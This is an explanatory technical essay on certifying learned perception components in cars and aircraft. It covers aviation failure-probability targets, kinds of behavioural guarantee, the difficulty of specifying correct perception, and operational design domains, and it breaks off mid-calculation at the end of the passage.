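# Certifying Learned Perception in Safety-Critical Systems and the Limits of Behavioural Guarantees

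## What is being certified, and what counts as a guarantee

Cars, aircraft, trains and robots increasingly use neural networks to interpret sensor data. The perception component is the part of the system that turns a camera image, or a sweep of radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), into a description of the surroundings, such as that a pedestrian is eleven metres ahead or that the runway is below and slightly to the left. Where a wrong description could kill someone, the manufacturer often has to convince an authority or an independent assessor that the product meets its safety requirements. Certification is the formal acceptance that it does, and a safety case is the structured argument and evidence behind that acceptance.

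Engineers have certified ordinary safety software for decades, but learned perception fits badly into the same process. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difficulty as a gap between two numbers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best model it cites classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly. Engineers commonly require a safety-critical system to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. The comparison is rough, because the two figures count different things.

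Two examples are enough here. The first is a car that brakes automatically when a pedestrian steps into its path. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned component of such a system. The second is an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway when landing. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) works through this example in detail. Durand and Dubois were at Xwing, a company seeking approval for an autonomous cargo aircraft, so they wrote as applicants rather than regulators.

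### From the camera to the brakes

A camera behind the car's windscreen produces an image, a grid of a few million numbers, perhaps ten times a second. The neural network takes in the grid and outputs a list of detections. Each detection has a box around part of the image, a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software drops the detections with low scores, links the remaining boxes from one frame to the next, and merges them with radar or lidar readings to get positions in metres and speeds in metres per second. A planner then computes where the car and the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. If their paths cross, the planner outputs a braking command, which a controller converts into brake pressure.

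The aircraft system works similarly, but less of it is learned. In the design of Durand and colleagues, the network only finds the four corners of the runway in the image. Conventional geometry computes the aircraft's position from those corners, a conventional tracker follows them across frames, and a health monitor checks the result, such as whether the runway matches the flight plan and whether the position has suddenly jumped. Satellite navigation and the airport's radio beams give separate estimates of the same position.

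Engineers train a perception network on examples rather than writing down what a pedestrian or a runway looks like. They collect images in which people have marked and named the objects, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numerical parameters, to reduce a loss function. The loss is a single number that adds up the network's errors on those images: missed objects, misnamed objects, and misplaced boxes. Training rarely reduces the loss to zero, and the National Academies committee notes that even a loss of zero would guarantee nothing about new images after deployment.

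Engineers test a network on data held back from training. Durand and colleagues trained their runway detector on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones, tuned it on images from ten further flights, and reserved 3,488 images from another nine flights for a final test set that the developers could not access. They split the data by landing so that frames from one approach could not appear in both the training set and the final test. Otherwise, the network could score well without having learned much, because frames taken a second apart are nearly identical.

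A detector can fail such a test by missing an object that is there (a false negative) or by listing one that isn't (a false positive). Engineers can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other by changing the confidence score below which the software discards an entry, which Durand and colleagues set at 0.7. Raising the threshold removes false positives but also some real objects. For the car, a false negative is worse because it can mean hitting someone, though braking hard for nothing is also dangerous when a lorry is close behind. For the aircraft, a false positive may well be worse. If the camera misses the runway, the aircraft still has other sources of guidance and the pilot or autopilot can go around, whereas mistaking a road for a runway could feed a wrong position into the landing.

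The comparison between 97.0 percent and one in a billion is imperfect because the first figure counts single photographs. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 images an hour, and if 3 percent came out wrong, that would be 1,080 bad frames. Most would do no harm, since missing a pedestrian in one frame and detecting them in the next delays the car's response by only a tenth of a second. But errors come in runs, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as glare or an odd posture, tends to hide the same pedestrian in the next twenty, and then the car doesn't brake. Accuracy per image doesn't measure how long these runs are.

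### How safety software earns approval

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the certification of whole aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a manufacturer to list what could go wrong with each function, grade each failure by its worst effect, and show that more severe failures are correspondingly less likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large transport aircraft, sets out the scale for doing this. The last column of the table below adds the development assurance level (DAL) that aviation practice assigns to each grade.

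| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | on the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

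British regulators derived the bottom row for Concorde and the airworthiness rules that followed it. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the budget equally, which gave each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA still treats the numbers as aids to judgement, and it also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

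So not every airborne component has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. In the notional hazard analysis of Durand and colleagues, failing to detect the runway counts as major, because many other parts check or replace the detector's output, and the target is 10⁻⁴ per approach. This leaves a network with a far smaller gap to close than the one the National Academies committee described. The committee also looks to system design for a solution, with extra sensors and fault detection around the network. The less strict target depends on the backups failing independently, though. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent, and fog can degrade several sensors at once.

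Software doesn't wear out, so we can't estimate its chance of failure from component lifetimes. It fails because someone made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and a complex program has too many states to test them all. The FAA therefore relies on development assurance, which requires a more rigorous process for writing and checking software when the possible effects of a failure are worse. The grade of rigour is called the integrity level. Industrial standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and the National Academies committee suggests traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as one of SIL 4. Car makers use automotive levels (ASIL) from A to D.

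The rules for aviation software are in the standard DO-178C. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant should satisfy every objective the standard sets for the software's assigned level, which means 71 at level A and 26 at level D. Throughout, the applicant maintains traceability by linking each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. The links also run backwards, so an assessor can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves and identify lines that serve none, which should not be there.

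Verification means checking whether engineers built the system to its specification, while validation means checking whether they built the right system for its purpose. A runway detector whose specification covers only daylight could pass every verification test and still be unsuitable for an aircraft that lands at night.

### Where the trace breaks

An assessor cannot trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement it serves. Durand and colleagues attribute this to three features of these models: they have millions of parameters, different subsets of the parameters matter for different images, and, unlike the constants of a conventional controller, none of the parameters comes from physics or from a requirement. The program that runs the network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and engineers could trace every line of it without learning whether the network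 can detect a child in a raincoat.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe a shift from deduction to induction. An algorithm now extracts from examples the rules that programmers used to write, so the notion of a specification has to expand to include the data and the learning process. The National Academies committee goes further and says that for a learned component the training examples *are* the specification. Such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible image, and it can contain requirements that nobody intended. The committee gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

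A missed pedestrian also does not fit the categories of failure that safety engineers are used to. The network has computed the output its weights determine, with no broken part and no programming mistake that anyone could find and correct.

Durand and colleagues propose tracing what they can by keeping versioned records of the data and the weights. They treat the network as a black box and judge it by measured performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. This is practical and works for any type of network, but it loses some of the evidence that tracing code to requirements used to provide. That tracing gave evidence that the software did nothing beyond its requirements, whereas a performance test covers only the conditions sampled. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method, in the sense of written assurance from a third party,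 yet existed for machine-learning software.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Without the trace, an applicant needs some other behavioural guarantee, meaning a justified statement that the component or system will stay within stated limits under stated assumptions. Researchers use the term for three quite different things.

Under a *worst-case guarantee*, the output f(x) has some property for every input x in a stated set S. For example, S might be all the images that differ from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most a small amount in each pixel. A proof might then establish that the network reports a pedestrian for every image in S, whether the image arises by chance or an attacker chooses it. The guarantee covers images in service only if they lie in S, and an image of a pedestrian in fog, or of a different pedestrian, does not. The National Academies committee calls the sets for which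 such proofs exist highly restrictive and adds that the methods do not scale to large networks, which leaves engineers dependent on testing.

A *statistical guarantee* bounds the probability of an error, P(f(x) is wrong) ≤ p, for inputs x drawn from a distribution D. It usually comes with a stated confidence, because the test sample may happen to contain unusually few errors. It applies to networks of any size and to natural images, including foggy ones. It assumes that service conditions follow D, but the committee says that practice violates the assumptions behind such bounds. An average error rate can also hide frequent errors on a rare group. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and the network misses every one of them, the overall miss rate rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

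The runway detector shows how much work D does. Durand and colleagues described an approach by two quantities, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway (up to four nautical miles), and assumed a probability distribution for each. In an illustrative run, which they stopped early on purpose, the estimated failure probability came out at 5.8 × 10⁻³, nearly sixty times the target. One of their suggested remedies is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, and then it would meet the target. Not a single weight changes. The statement became true because it is now about easier images, which is perfectly legitimate so long as the aircraft really does ignore the detector further out. (Engineers call such a list of permitted conditions the operational design domain.)

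A *system guarantee* is about harm, and concerns the network only indirectly. If s is the state of the whole machine, including its position and speed, and U is the set of unsafe states, such as those in which a car hits a pedestrian, the guarantee is that s stays outside U for the whole journey, either with certainty or with a stated probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the problem as a loop. Perception is a black box whose errors depend on an unknown, random environment. Its estimate goes to a known controller, which moves the vehicle, and the camera then records a different image. An error at one moment therefore changes which errors are possible at the next.

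A system guarantee assumes that the vehicle moves as the model predicts, that perception errors stay within the bound used in the proof, and that the environment resembles the one that supplied the data. The second and third assumptions are worst-case or statistical claims about perception, so the guarantee inherits the weaknesses of those claims. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a trade-off between formal analysis of the whole loop, which is hard to scale once the model includes pixels, and purely data-driven bounds, which often ignore what engineers know about the vehicle's motion and are far too cautious as a result. Recent work combines the two approaches.

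A system guarantee covers the outcome people care about, such as whether a car avoids a collision. How accurate the car's detector must be depends on when the car brakes. Missing every tenth frame may be acceptable if it brakes early, but even a near-perfect detector may be useless if it brakes late.

### Unstructured surroundings and adversaries

Surroundings are unstructured when nobody can list in advance what will appear in them. The National Academies committee calls these open worlds, in contrast to closed worlds that engineers have fully mapped and modelled. A city street is a very open world, where people may push prams, carry mattresses, or step out from between parked vans in carnival costume. A runway approach is much closer to a closed one. Xwing's cargo airline served 65 airports, and Durand and colleagues trained on all of their runways, which would be impossible with pedestrians.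 They call this policy "healthy" overfitting. Even on those runways, the aircraft can still meet low sun in the lens, fresh snow over the markings, or a parked vehicle.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen to make the network fail. In a well-known demonstration, a change too small for people to see made a network label a school bus as an ostrich. That attack altered the image file directly, but researchers have also fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers. For the car, an adversary might be someone with a printed pattern on a jacket or a road sign, and for the aircraft, someone who paints or lights up a false runway edge. Durand and colleagues think interference with the image is unlikely at an airport. They may be right, but the 10⁻⁹ figure doesn't support this view, because the FAA's definition of the external events that a safety analysis must consider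 excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

Adversaries and open-world conditions weaken the guarantees in different ways. A statistical guarantee offers very little protection against an attacker, who does not draw inputs from D and will search for the one image in a million that causes a failure. A worst-case guarantee holds as long as the attack stays inside S, but a sticker usually falls outside it. In an open world, neither S nor D is likely to include situations nobody anticipated. Engineers can add a detector for novel inputs, but relying on its measured accuracy means assuming that known novelties are typical of future ones, and the National Academies committee found no way to check that assumption before deployment.

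## Why correct perception is hard to specify

A specification states which outputs count as correct for which inputs, and for most software it is far simpler than the program. A sorting program may be long and complicated, but its specification requires only that the output contain the same numbers as the input, with no number smaller than the one before it. Anyone can check a result against this specification without knowing how the program works.

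A specification for a pedestrian detector would begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian", and it would then have to define which images those are. A one-megapixel colour image is three million numbers between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has about seven million digits. Almost all of them look like static. A few show pedestrians, but a large share of their pixel values change at once if the person takes a step or the sun goes behind a cloud, so no set of limits on individual pixels can pick these images out. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that the task is circular. A rule that could report without error whether and where any array of pixels showed pedestrians would already be a perfect detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

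### The grounding problem

The obvious alternative is to define a pedestrian in words and translate the words into logic. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try this with a standing figure. Slightly simplified, their condition for an image I is that it contains parts l, l′, a, a′, t and h such that

Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, a, a′, t, h).

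The formula is precise, but a computer can't evaluate it, because it would first have to decide whether some patch of pixels is a leg. "Leg" is just as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" was. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Defining a leg as a thigh, a knee and a shin only adds more undefined words.

The English definition is also incomplete. It leaves out someone in a wheelchair, someone who has lost an arm, and someone whose head is behind a road sign. The safety engineer Simon Burton uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what engineers manage to specify. Suppose people intend the car to avoid hitting anyone, and the specification asks the network to report every upright human figure within forty metres. Verification could show that the network meets this specification perfectly, and the car could still run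 over a crawling toddler.

The lack of a complete specification is a problem for car makers because ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of automotive electronics and software, assumes that engineers can specify each component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki checked which of the standard's methods still apply without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. By that weighting, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even for a program whose logic engineers can read, unlike a neural network's.

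### Labelled data and partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki deny that training examples are an adequate substitute for a specification, although the National Academies committee treats them as the specification. A specification constrains an unlimited number of cases, including those nobody has seen. Each label gives the right answer for only one image, so a network that agrees with every label has been shown to be correct only on a finite list of images. Engineers can properly specify the data set itself. Salay and Czarnecki would require it to cover the range of expected inputs, with more examples where a mistake would do more harm. An assessor can check a data set against this requirement, but the requirement does not constrain what the network does with a new image.

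Engineers can also write down part of what they want. Salay and Czarnecki recommend finding the strongest partial specification available, and they describe several forms it could take:

- A *sufficient condition* guarantees that something is a pedestrian, as the formula with legs and arms is meant to do.
- A *necessary condition* holds for every pedestrian. Their example is being less than eight feet tall.
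- An *invariance* is a change to the image that should leave the answer alone. If F is the detector and g shifts the picture one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.
- A *constraint from context* uses the rest of the scene. A figure inside a shop window, for instance, may well be a mannequin.

A partial specification applies to images nobody has collected, and engineers can use it during training or as a plausibility check while the car is driving. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when a detector is unsure about an object, the car could treat it as a pedestrian if it is under eight feet tall.

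But these conditions are weak. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies the height limit, because it never reports anything too tall, and it satisfies every invariance, because its answer never changes. Only the sufficient condition rules it out, and that condition is subject to the grounding problem. The invariance isn't quite true either. If we shift an image one pixel to the right enough times, the pedestrian leaves the frame and the answer should change. To repair the rule, we would have to add "as long as the pedestrian is still in view", which uses "pedestrian", the word we were trying to define.

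Sometimes it is better to change the requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be completely specified, but Salay and Czarnecki think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, because radar or lidar can measure whether something solid is there. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement is stricter, and they propose meeting it with conventional programming instead of a trained network. This may be enough for emergency braking, but not for a planner that must allow for sudden movements by a person but not by a bollard, or choose which of two obstacles to hit when it can't avoid both.

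### Using people as the reference

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base their requirement on human performance instead of a definition of the object. They reason that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's judgement, it shouldn't affect the network's. To find out how much change people can tolerate, they showed photographs to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They had altered some of the photographs in one of eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise. They scored each alteration from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (loss of all visual information) and looked for the score at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ImageNet photographs it was 0.84, so a network's accuracy on photographs with frost up to that score must be at least as high as on the originals.

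An engineer can test this requirement automatically. When Hu and colleagues added noise within the human limit, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points. They counted this as a failure because they could not rule out a drop with 95 percent confidence. They also wrote a version that needs no labels. It requires the network's answers before and after the change to agree as often as they do when the change is minimal.

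The requirement only limits how much a network gets worse, though, so a network that was inaccurate to begin with can still meet it. In a small worked example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 passes despite being right on only a third of the original images, because it is also right on a third of the altered ones. The limits are also specific to one kind of image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a manufacturer that changed its cameras might have to repeat the experiment with people. The scale also covers only changes such as noise, blur and lighting, and not a new viewpoint or a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

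### Simulators and learned definitions

A simulated pedestrian exists as an entry in a list of settings before it exists as pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this to escape the circularity they describe. Let s be the simulator's settings, including the weather and the number and positions of the pedestrians, and let S be the set of all permitted settings. The simulator g turns s into an image g(s), and the perception network p tries to recover the settings from the image. Correct perception then means that

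‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s in S,

or in words, that the network recovers the settings to within a tolerance ε. Engineers can leave out settings that don't matter, such as the decoration of buildings. Every term in the statement has a definition, and a proof would cover all the images the simulator could ever produce.

The drawback is that "pedestrian" now means whatever the simulator draws. If it never draws anyone under an umbrella, the proof doesn't cover people under umbrellas. A proof also needs a description of the simulator in logic, and a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left that problem for later. Their demonstration used small black-and-white images in which each obstacle is a single white pixel, and the network had to signal a change of direction whenever a white pixel appeared in the lower half. They report proving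 that the network always does so, but they left the detailed results for a later version of the paper. As they acknowledge, an obstacle in these images can be formally defined without a simulator, so the example doesn't test the method on objects that lack a formal definition.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, got further by replacing the simulator with a second neural network trained to generate its images. Verification software can already analyse neural networks, so it can analyse the two joined end to end. The generator took a car's true distance from a lane marking and its angle to the line, and produced a 16-by-16-pixel image. The perception network then estimated the distance from that image. Serrano and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a driving simulator.

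The first experiment divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and checked whether the network's estimate was within 25 centimetres of the truth at every point in each cell. The software proved this for 218 cells, found a counterexample in 56, and could not decide the other 126. The run took 208 hours. In a second experiment, some of the lane markings had gaps. Even with the tolerance relaxed to 50 centimetres, the software proved only 89 of 242 cells correct and found counterexamples in 88. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle at which the network fails, so an engineer knows where to collect more data.

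Serrano and colleagues describe the result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is the generator. The proof covers infinitely many images, but only ones the generator can produce. These images scored 0.823 against the simulator's on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical. The proof does not limit how much a generated image may differ from what a camera would record at the same spot, and the simulator's images also differ from a real road. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the generator is, and the only evidence for that is statistical.

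Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to head towards. They wanted to prove that it never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right, but nobody can express "bends to the right" as limits on pixels. So they trained a small network to recognise such bends from the values in the Audi network's late layers. They then proved that, as long as those values stayed within the range seen in training, the small network would never report a right-hand bend while the Audi network output a point far to the left.

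This proof depends on the small network recognising right-hand bends perfectly. If it misses some, the proof does not cover those images, and the guarantee becomes statistical. A monitor in the car also has to check that the values in the late layers stay within the range assumed in the proof. Even then, Cheng and colleagues could not prove that the Audi network never suggests going straight on at a right-hand bend. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the small network did hardly better than chance, probably because the late layers no longer held the information.

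### When the geometry is known

Runway markings are different, because airports paint them to published dimensions. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use this to put a limit on the error of a network that estimates a camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, relative to a flat target. They describe the target as a set of polygons, 19 of them for the runway markings. For a pose ξ, a corner v of a polygon lands on the camera's sensor at

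λ = K(R(ξ)v + T(ξ)),

where R and T rotate and shift the corner into the camera's frame of reference, and K contains the focal length and image size. (Dividing by the last coordinate of λ gives the position in pixels.) Filling in the polygons produces a black-and-white image. Serrano and colleagues had to learn their generator from examples, but here every number comes from the camera and the target. The right answer for each image is the pose that produced it, so the specification is complete: the estimate must be within a stated distance of ξ, for every ξ in a stated region.

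Santa Cruz and colleagues trained a network on these images and then tested it on a regular grid of poses, more than five million for the runway. Any other pose lies close to a grid point, so its error can't be much larger, provided that the image and the estimate change only gradually between the two. This gives the bound

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error found on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ bounds how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ bounds how fast the estimate changes with the image.

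The "runway" was a scale model of 30 by 10 centimetres, viewed from 1.2 to 4 metres away. The largest error on the grid was 1.96 metres and 24.5 degrees, and the proven bound was 2.03 metres and 31.5 degrees. The position bound is only slightly larger than the measured error, but that error is already about half the greatest viewing distance, far too much for landing an aircraft. The most accurate conventional geometric method had a median error of 2.3 centimetres, compared with 12.8 for the network. However, that method has no comparable bound and found no acceptable answer for about a tenth of the poses, while the network always gave one.

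The bound assumes a calibrated camera, a target fully in view, and an image that differs from the ideal one by at most a set number of pixels, which an extra term in the formula accounts for. A large object in front of the markings or a change in the overall lighting can alter more pixels than this limit allows. Other objects must also stay mostly clear of the target, and poses that look alike must be close together. Santa Cruz and colleagues checked this last condition only at the grid points, where no two images were identical.

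L₁, which is set to 1, also poses a problem. A black-and-white pixel flips all at once, sometimes after an arbitrarily small camera movement, so no finite L₁ works for every pair of poses. The proof would need a version of this limit that applies only to movements above some minimum size. This flaw looks repairable and is a much smaller problem than not knowing what a pedestrian looks like.

### The comparison with human drivers

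Authorities license human drivers even though nobody can write down what a driver counts as a pedestrian, so it may seem unfair to demand a complete specification of correct perception for a network. This objection is partly right, because if we accept human perception without such a specification, we can't make one a precondition for accepting perception in general.

Before granting a driving licence, an examiner watches a candidate drive for perhaps forty minutes and sees them deal with a handful of pedestrians. This tiny sample is convincing only because the examiner already knows so much about human eyesight, including that someone who notices a woman in a blue coat will also notice her in a red one. A network that completed the same drive would have demonstrated much less, because the examiner has no such knowledge about networks and so can't assume that the result extends to other coats.

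*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested 7,718 people and a range of image classifiers on 14 kinds of image damage, from barely visible to total. No classifier matched people across the whole range, although a few did slightly better at particular levels. Those models are now at least two years old, and the task was to name objects in photographs, not to drive, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current driving systems. More relevant here, different types of noise affected people in much the same way but affected the networks differently. Results with one type of noise are therefore a good guide to how a person will cope with another, but a weaker guide to how a network will.

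One advantage of testing a network rather than a person is that the results are evidence about every car that runs the same weights with the same sensors. A manufacturer could therefore collect far more evidence about its network than a driving examiner has about a candidate. It would also need more, because every car in the fleet would fail in the same situations.

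## Describing the operating environment and how the description changes the argument

A specification of correct perception must state where it applies. For example, the manufacturer of a runway detector may not want to promise that it works in snow. The operational design domain (ODD) sets out the permitted conditions, including place, weather, light, speed and other traffic. The main argument of a safety case then has to cover only those conditions, but the applicant must also explain what happens when the system leaves them.

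### Writing a domain down

Standards for road vehicles sort the possible operating conditions into a taxonomy that engineers can go through category by category. The British Standards Institution published an early one, PAS 1883, in 2020. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, is the international standard. It has three branches. Scenery includes lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces, environment includes weather, dust, light and radio connections, and dynamic elements include the vehicle itself and other road users.

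For the car that brakes for pedestrians, a few lines of such a domain might look like this (the values are only illustrative):

| Branch | Attribute | Include or exclude | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Include | Urban roads with one or two lanes each way |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Exclude | Any |
| Environment | Rainfall | Include | 0 to 5 mm per hour |
| Environment | Light | Include | At least 1,000 lux |
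| Dynamic elements | Speed of the car | Include | 0 to 50 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Include | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, lorries |

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adapt this format for aircraft and explain how to read it. The system must work with every combination of the values the table includes. The car above must therefore cope with 5 mm of rain at 50 km/h in the weakest permitted light, even if no one has tested that combination. The system must not operate, or must switch off, at any value the table excludes.

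When a manufacturer leaves an attribute out of the table, it implicitly assumes that the attribute makes no difference. The table above, for example, omits the slope of the road and pedestrians' clothing. Werner and colleagues say developers must check these assumptions, but an omission is easy to miss because the table has no row for it.

The format also can't make one value depend on another. A manufacturer might want to allow 50 km/h on dry roads but only 30 km/h in rain. The table can only list the wider range, which also permits 50 km/h in rain. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the format can't express conditions that depend on time.

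### From the system's domain to the network's

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants two descriptions of the operating environment. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning, a forerunner of the formal specifications it proposed in November 2025, defines the *operational domain* (OD) as the set of conditions for the whole system and the *operational design domain* (ODD) as the set for the learned component alone. Car makers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, so it's worth checking which meaning an author intends.

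One of EASA's examples is a camera system that helps pilots land. The system's operational domain lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The network's ODD adds at least brightness and contrast, because the network receives pixels and no direct information about the weather. The ODD's ranges may be narrower than the system's. For example, engineers might restrict the network to weather in which it meets its requirements, and use other equipment in other weather. Occasionally they make a range wider than the system needs, because training on extra conditions can improve the network.

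The network's ODD determines which data the engineers have to collect. EASA expects an applicant to trace each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the system's domain, if there is one, set quality requirements for the corresponding data, and collect the data accordingly. If the ODD includes wet runways and the data set contains none, an assessor can point to the gap. EASA wants both a range and a distribution for each parameter. A range shows that rain may fall during an approach, but a statistical guarantee also depends on how often it does.

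Werner and colleagues work through the step from system to network for a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and recommends a manoeuvre. It takes positions from GPS and from other aircraft's radio broadcasts, so it has no camera, but the same steps would apply to one. For each attribute of the system, they ask whether it affects the network's task, and they convert it into the quantity that the network receives. They then add properties of the sensors and anything else that might change the right answer. The system's domain has 37 entries, and the ODD of the network that recommends climbs and descents has 16. These are some of the changes:

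| Whole system | Climb-and-descent network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Altitude difference of up to 10,000 feet | Only the difference affects the advice |
| No terrain or structures | No entry | A separate system warns of the ground |
| GPS positioning | No GPS error | Errors are usually small at altitude |
| A pilot, on board or remote | Reaction time of 0 seconds | Earlier research assumed the same |

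The figure of 10,000 feet follows from other entries. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network deals with conflicts up to a minute ahead, so two aircraft more than 10,000 feet apart vertically can't meet in that time. The last row is harder to defend because no pilot reacts in zero seconds. Taken literally, it excludes every flight with a human pilot from the domain. A real safety case would need a realistic figure, and probably new training data to match. Werner and colleagues also left the distributions blank for every attribute that varies, because nobody had yet collected the necessary data.

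For a second network, which recommends turns, they list 16 attributes, while an EU-funded research project had listed only six for the same task. The shorter list omits the type of aircraft, so developers who followed it could build a data set containing only helicopters. It also omits how sharply the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. The longer list is clearly better, but the method doesn't show that 16 attributes are enough. EASA would rely on the judgement of experts to decide whether the list is complete.

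### A runway domain in detail

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) define a domain for a network that finds runways and then generate images to match it. The domain covers the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the start of the runway. The aircraft must be within 3 degrees of the centreline and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, measured from a point 305 metres beyond the start of the runway.

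These angles describe a cone. At 6,000 metres, the aircraft may be up to 6,000 × tan 3° ≈ 314 metres to either side of the centreline and between about 200 and 570 metres above the runway. At 280 metres, it may be only 15 metres to either side and between about 18 and 53 metres up. The nose may point up to 5 degrees above the horizon or 15 degrees below it. The limits on heading and bank depend on the distance:

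| Distance to the runway | Heading relative to the runway | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | up to 24° either way | up to 30° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | up to 24° either way | up to 15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | up to 18.5° either way | up to 10° |

The range of one attribute, bank angle, has to depend on another, distance from the runway. The simple include-or-exclude format would allow a bank of 30 degrees at every distance, including 280 metres from the runway, when the aircraft may be less than 20 metres up.

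Bougacha and colleagues began with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite pictures, which left 260 airports and close to 980 runways. Every runway must have the row of stripes that marks its start. The weather is always good, partly because some of the image sources can't render anything else. Selecting airports and weather to suit the available images is reasonable for a research data set, but an airline can't choose its destinations or weather that way.

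They drew ten random poses in each of the three distance bands for every runway and rendered them with five image sources, including Google Earth and two flight simulators. About 110,000 images remained after they discarded faulty ones, such as those with the camera inside a hill. Every pose within the limits was equally likely, whereas real approaches cluster around the centreline and the standard descent path, so the miss rate on these images does not estimate the miss rate in service.

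The domain applies to each runway separately, because an image of a large airport can show one runway the aircraft is lined up with and another it isn't. Bougacha and colleagues also marked a band just outside the domain, where at least one parameter is beyond its limit but within twice that limit. They trained one network to find only runways inside the domain and another to find those in the band as well. On the test images, the first network still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the band, and the second found 7,808.

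The second network scored lower on runways inside the domain, at 0.87 against 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But this scoring counted every runway the network detected in the band as a false positive. When Bougacha and colleagues stopped penalising those detections, both networks scored about 0.97. Training a little beyond the boundary therefore seems to hardly reduce performance inside the domain, which supports EASA's allowance for wider ranges.

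The first network also detected more than half of the runways in the band, even though it had been trained to ignore them, so a detection is poor evidence that the aircraft is inside the domain. A system that has to determine whether the aircraft has left the domain must use another source, such as satellite navigation.

### The risk of leaving the domain

Suppose that a system causes harm at a rate of r per hour while it is inside its domain. It leaves the domain λ times per hour, a fraction u of these exits go unnoticed, and an unnoticed exit causes harm with probability h. Then

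risk per hour = r + λ × u × h.

Let r be 10⁻⁷, and let the system leave its domain once every thousand hours. If 1 percent of exits go unnoticed and 1 percent of those end in harm, the risk is

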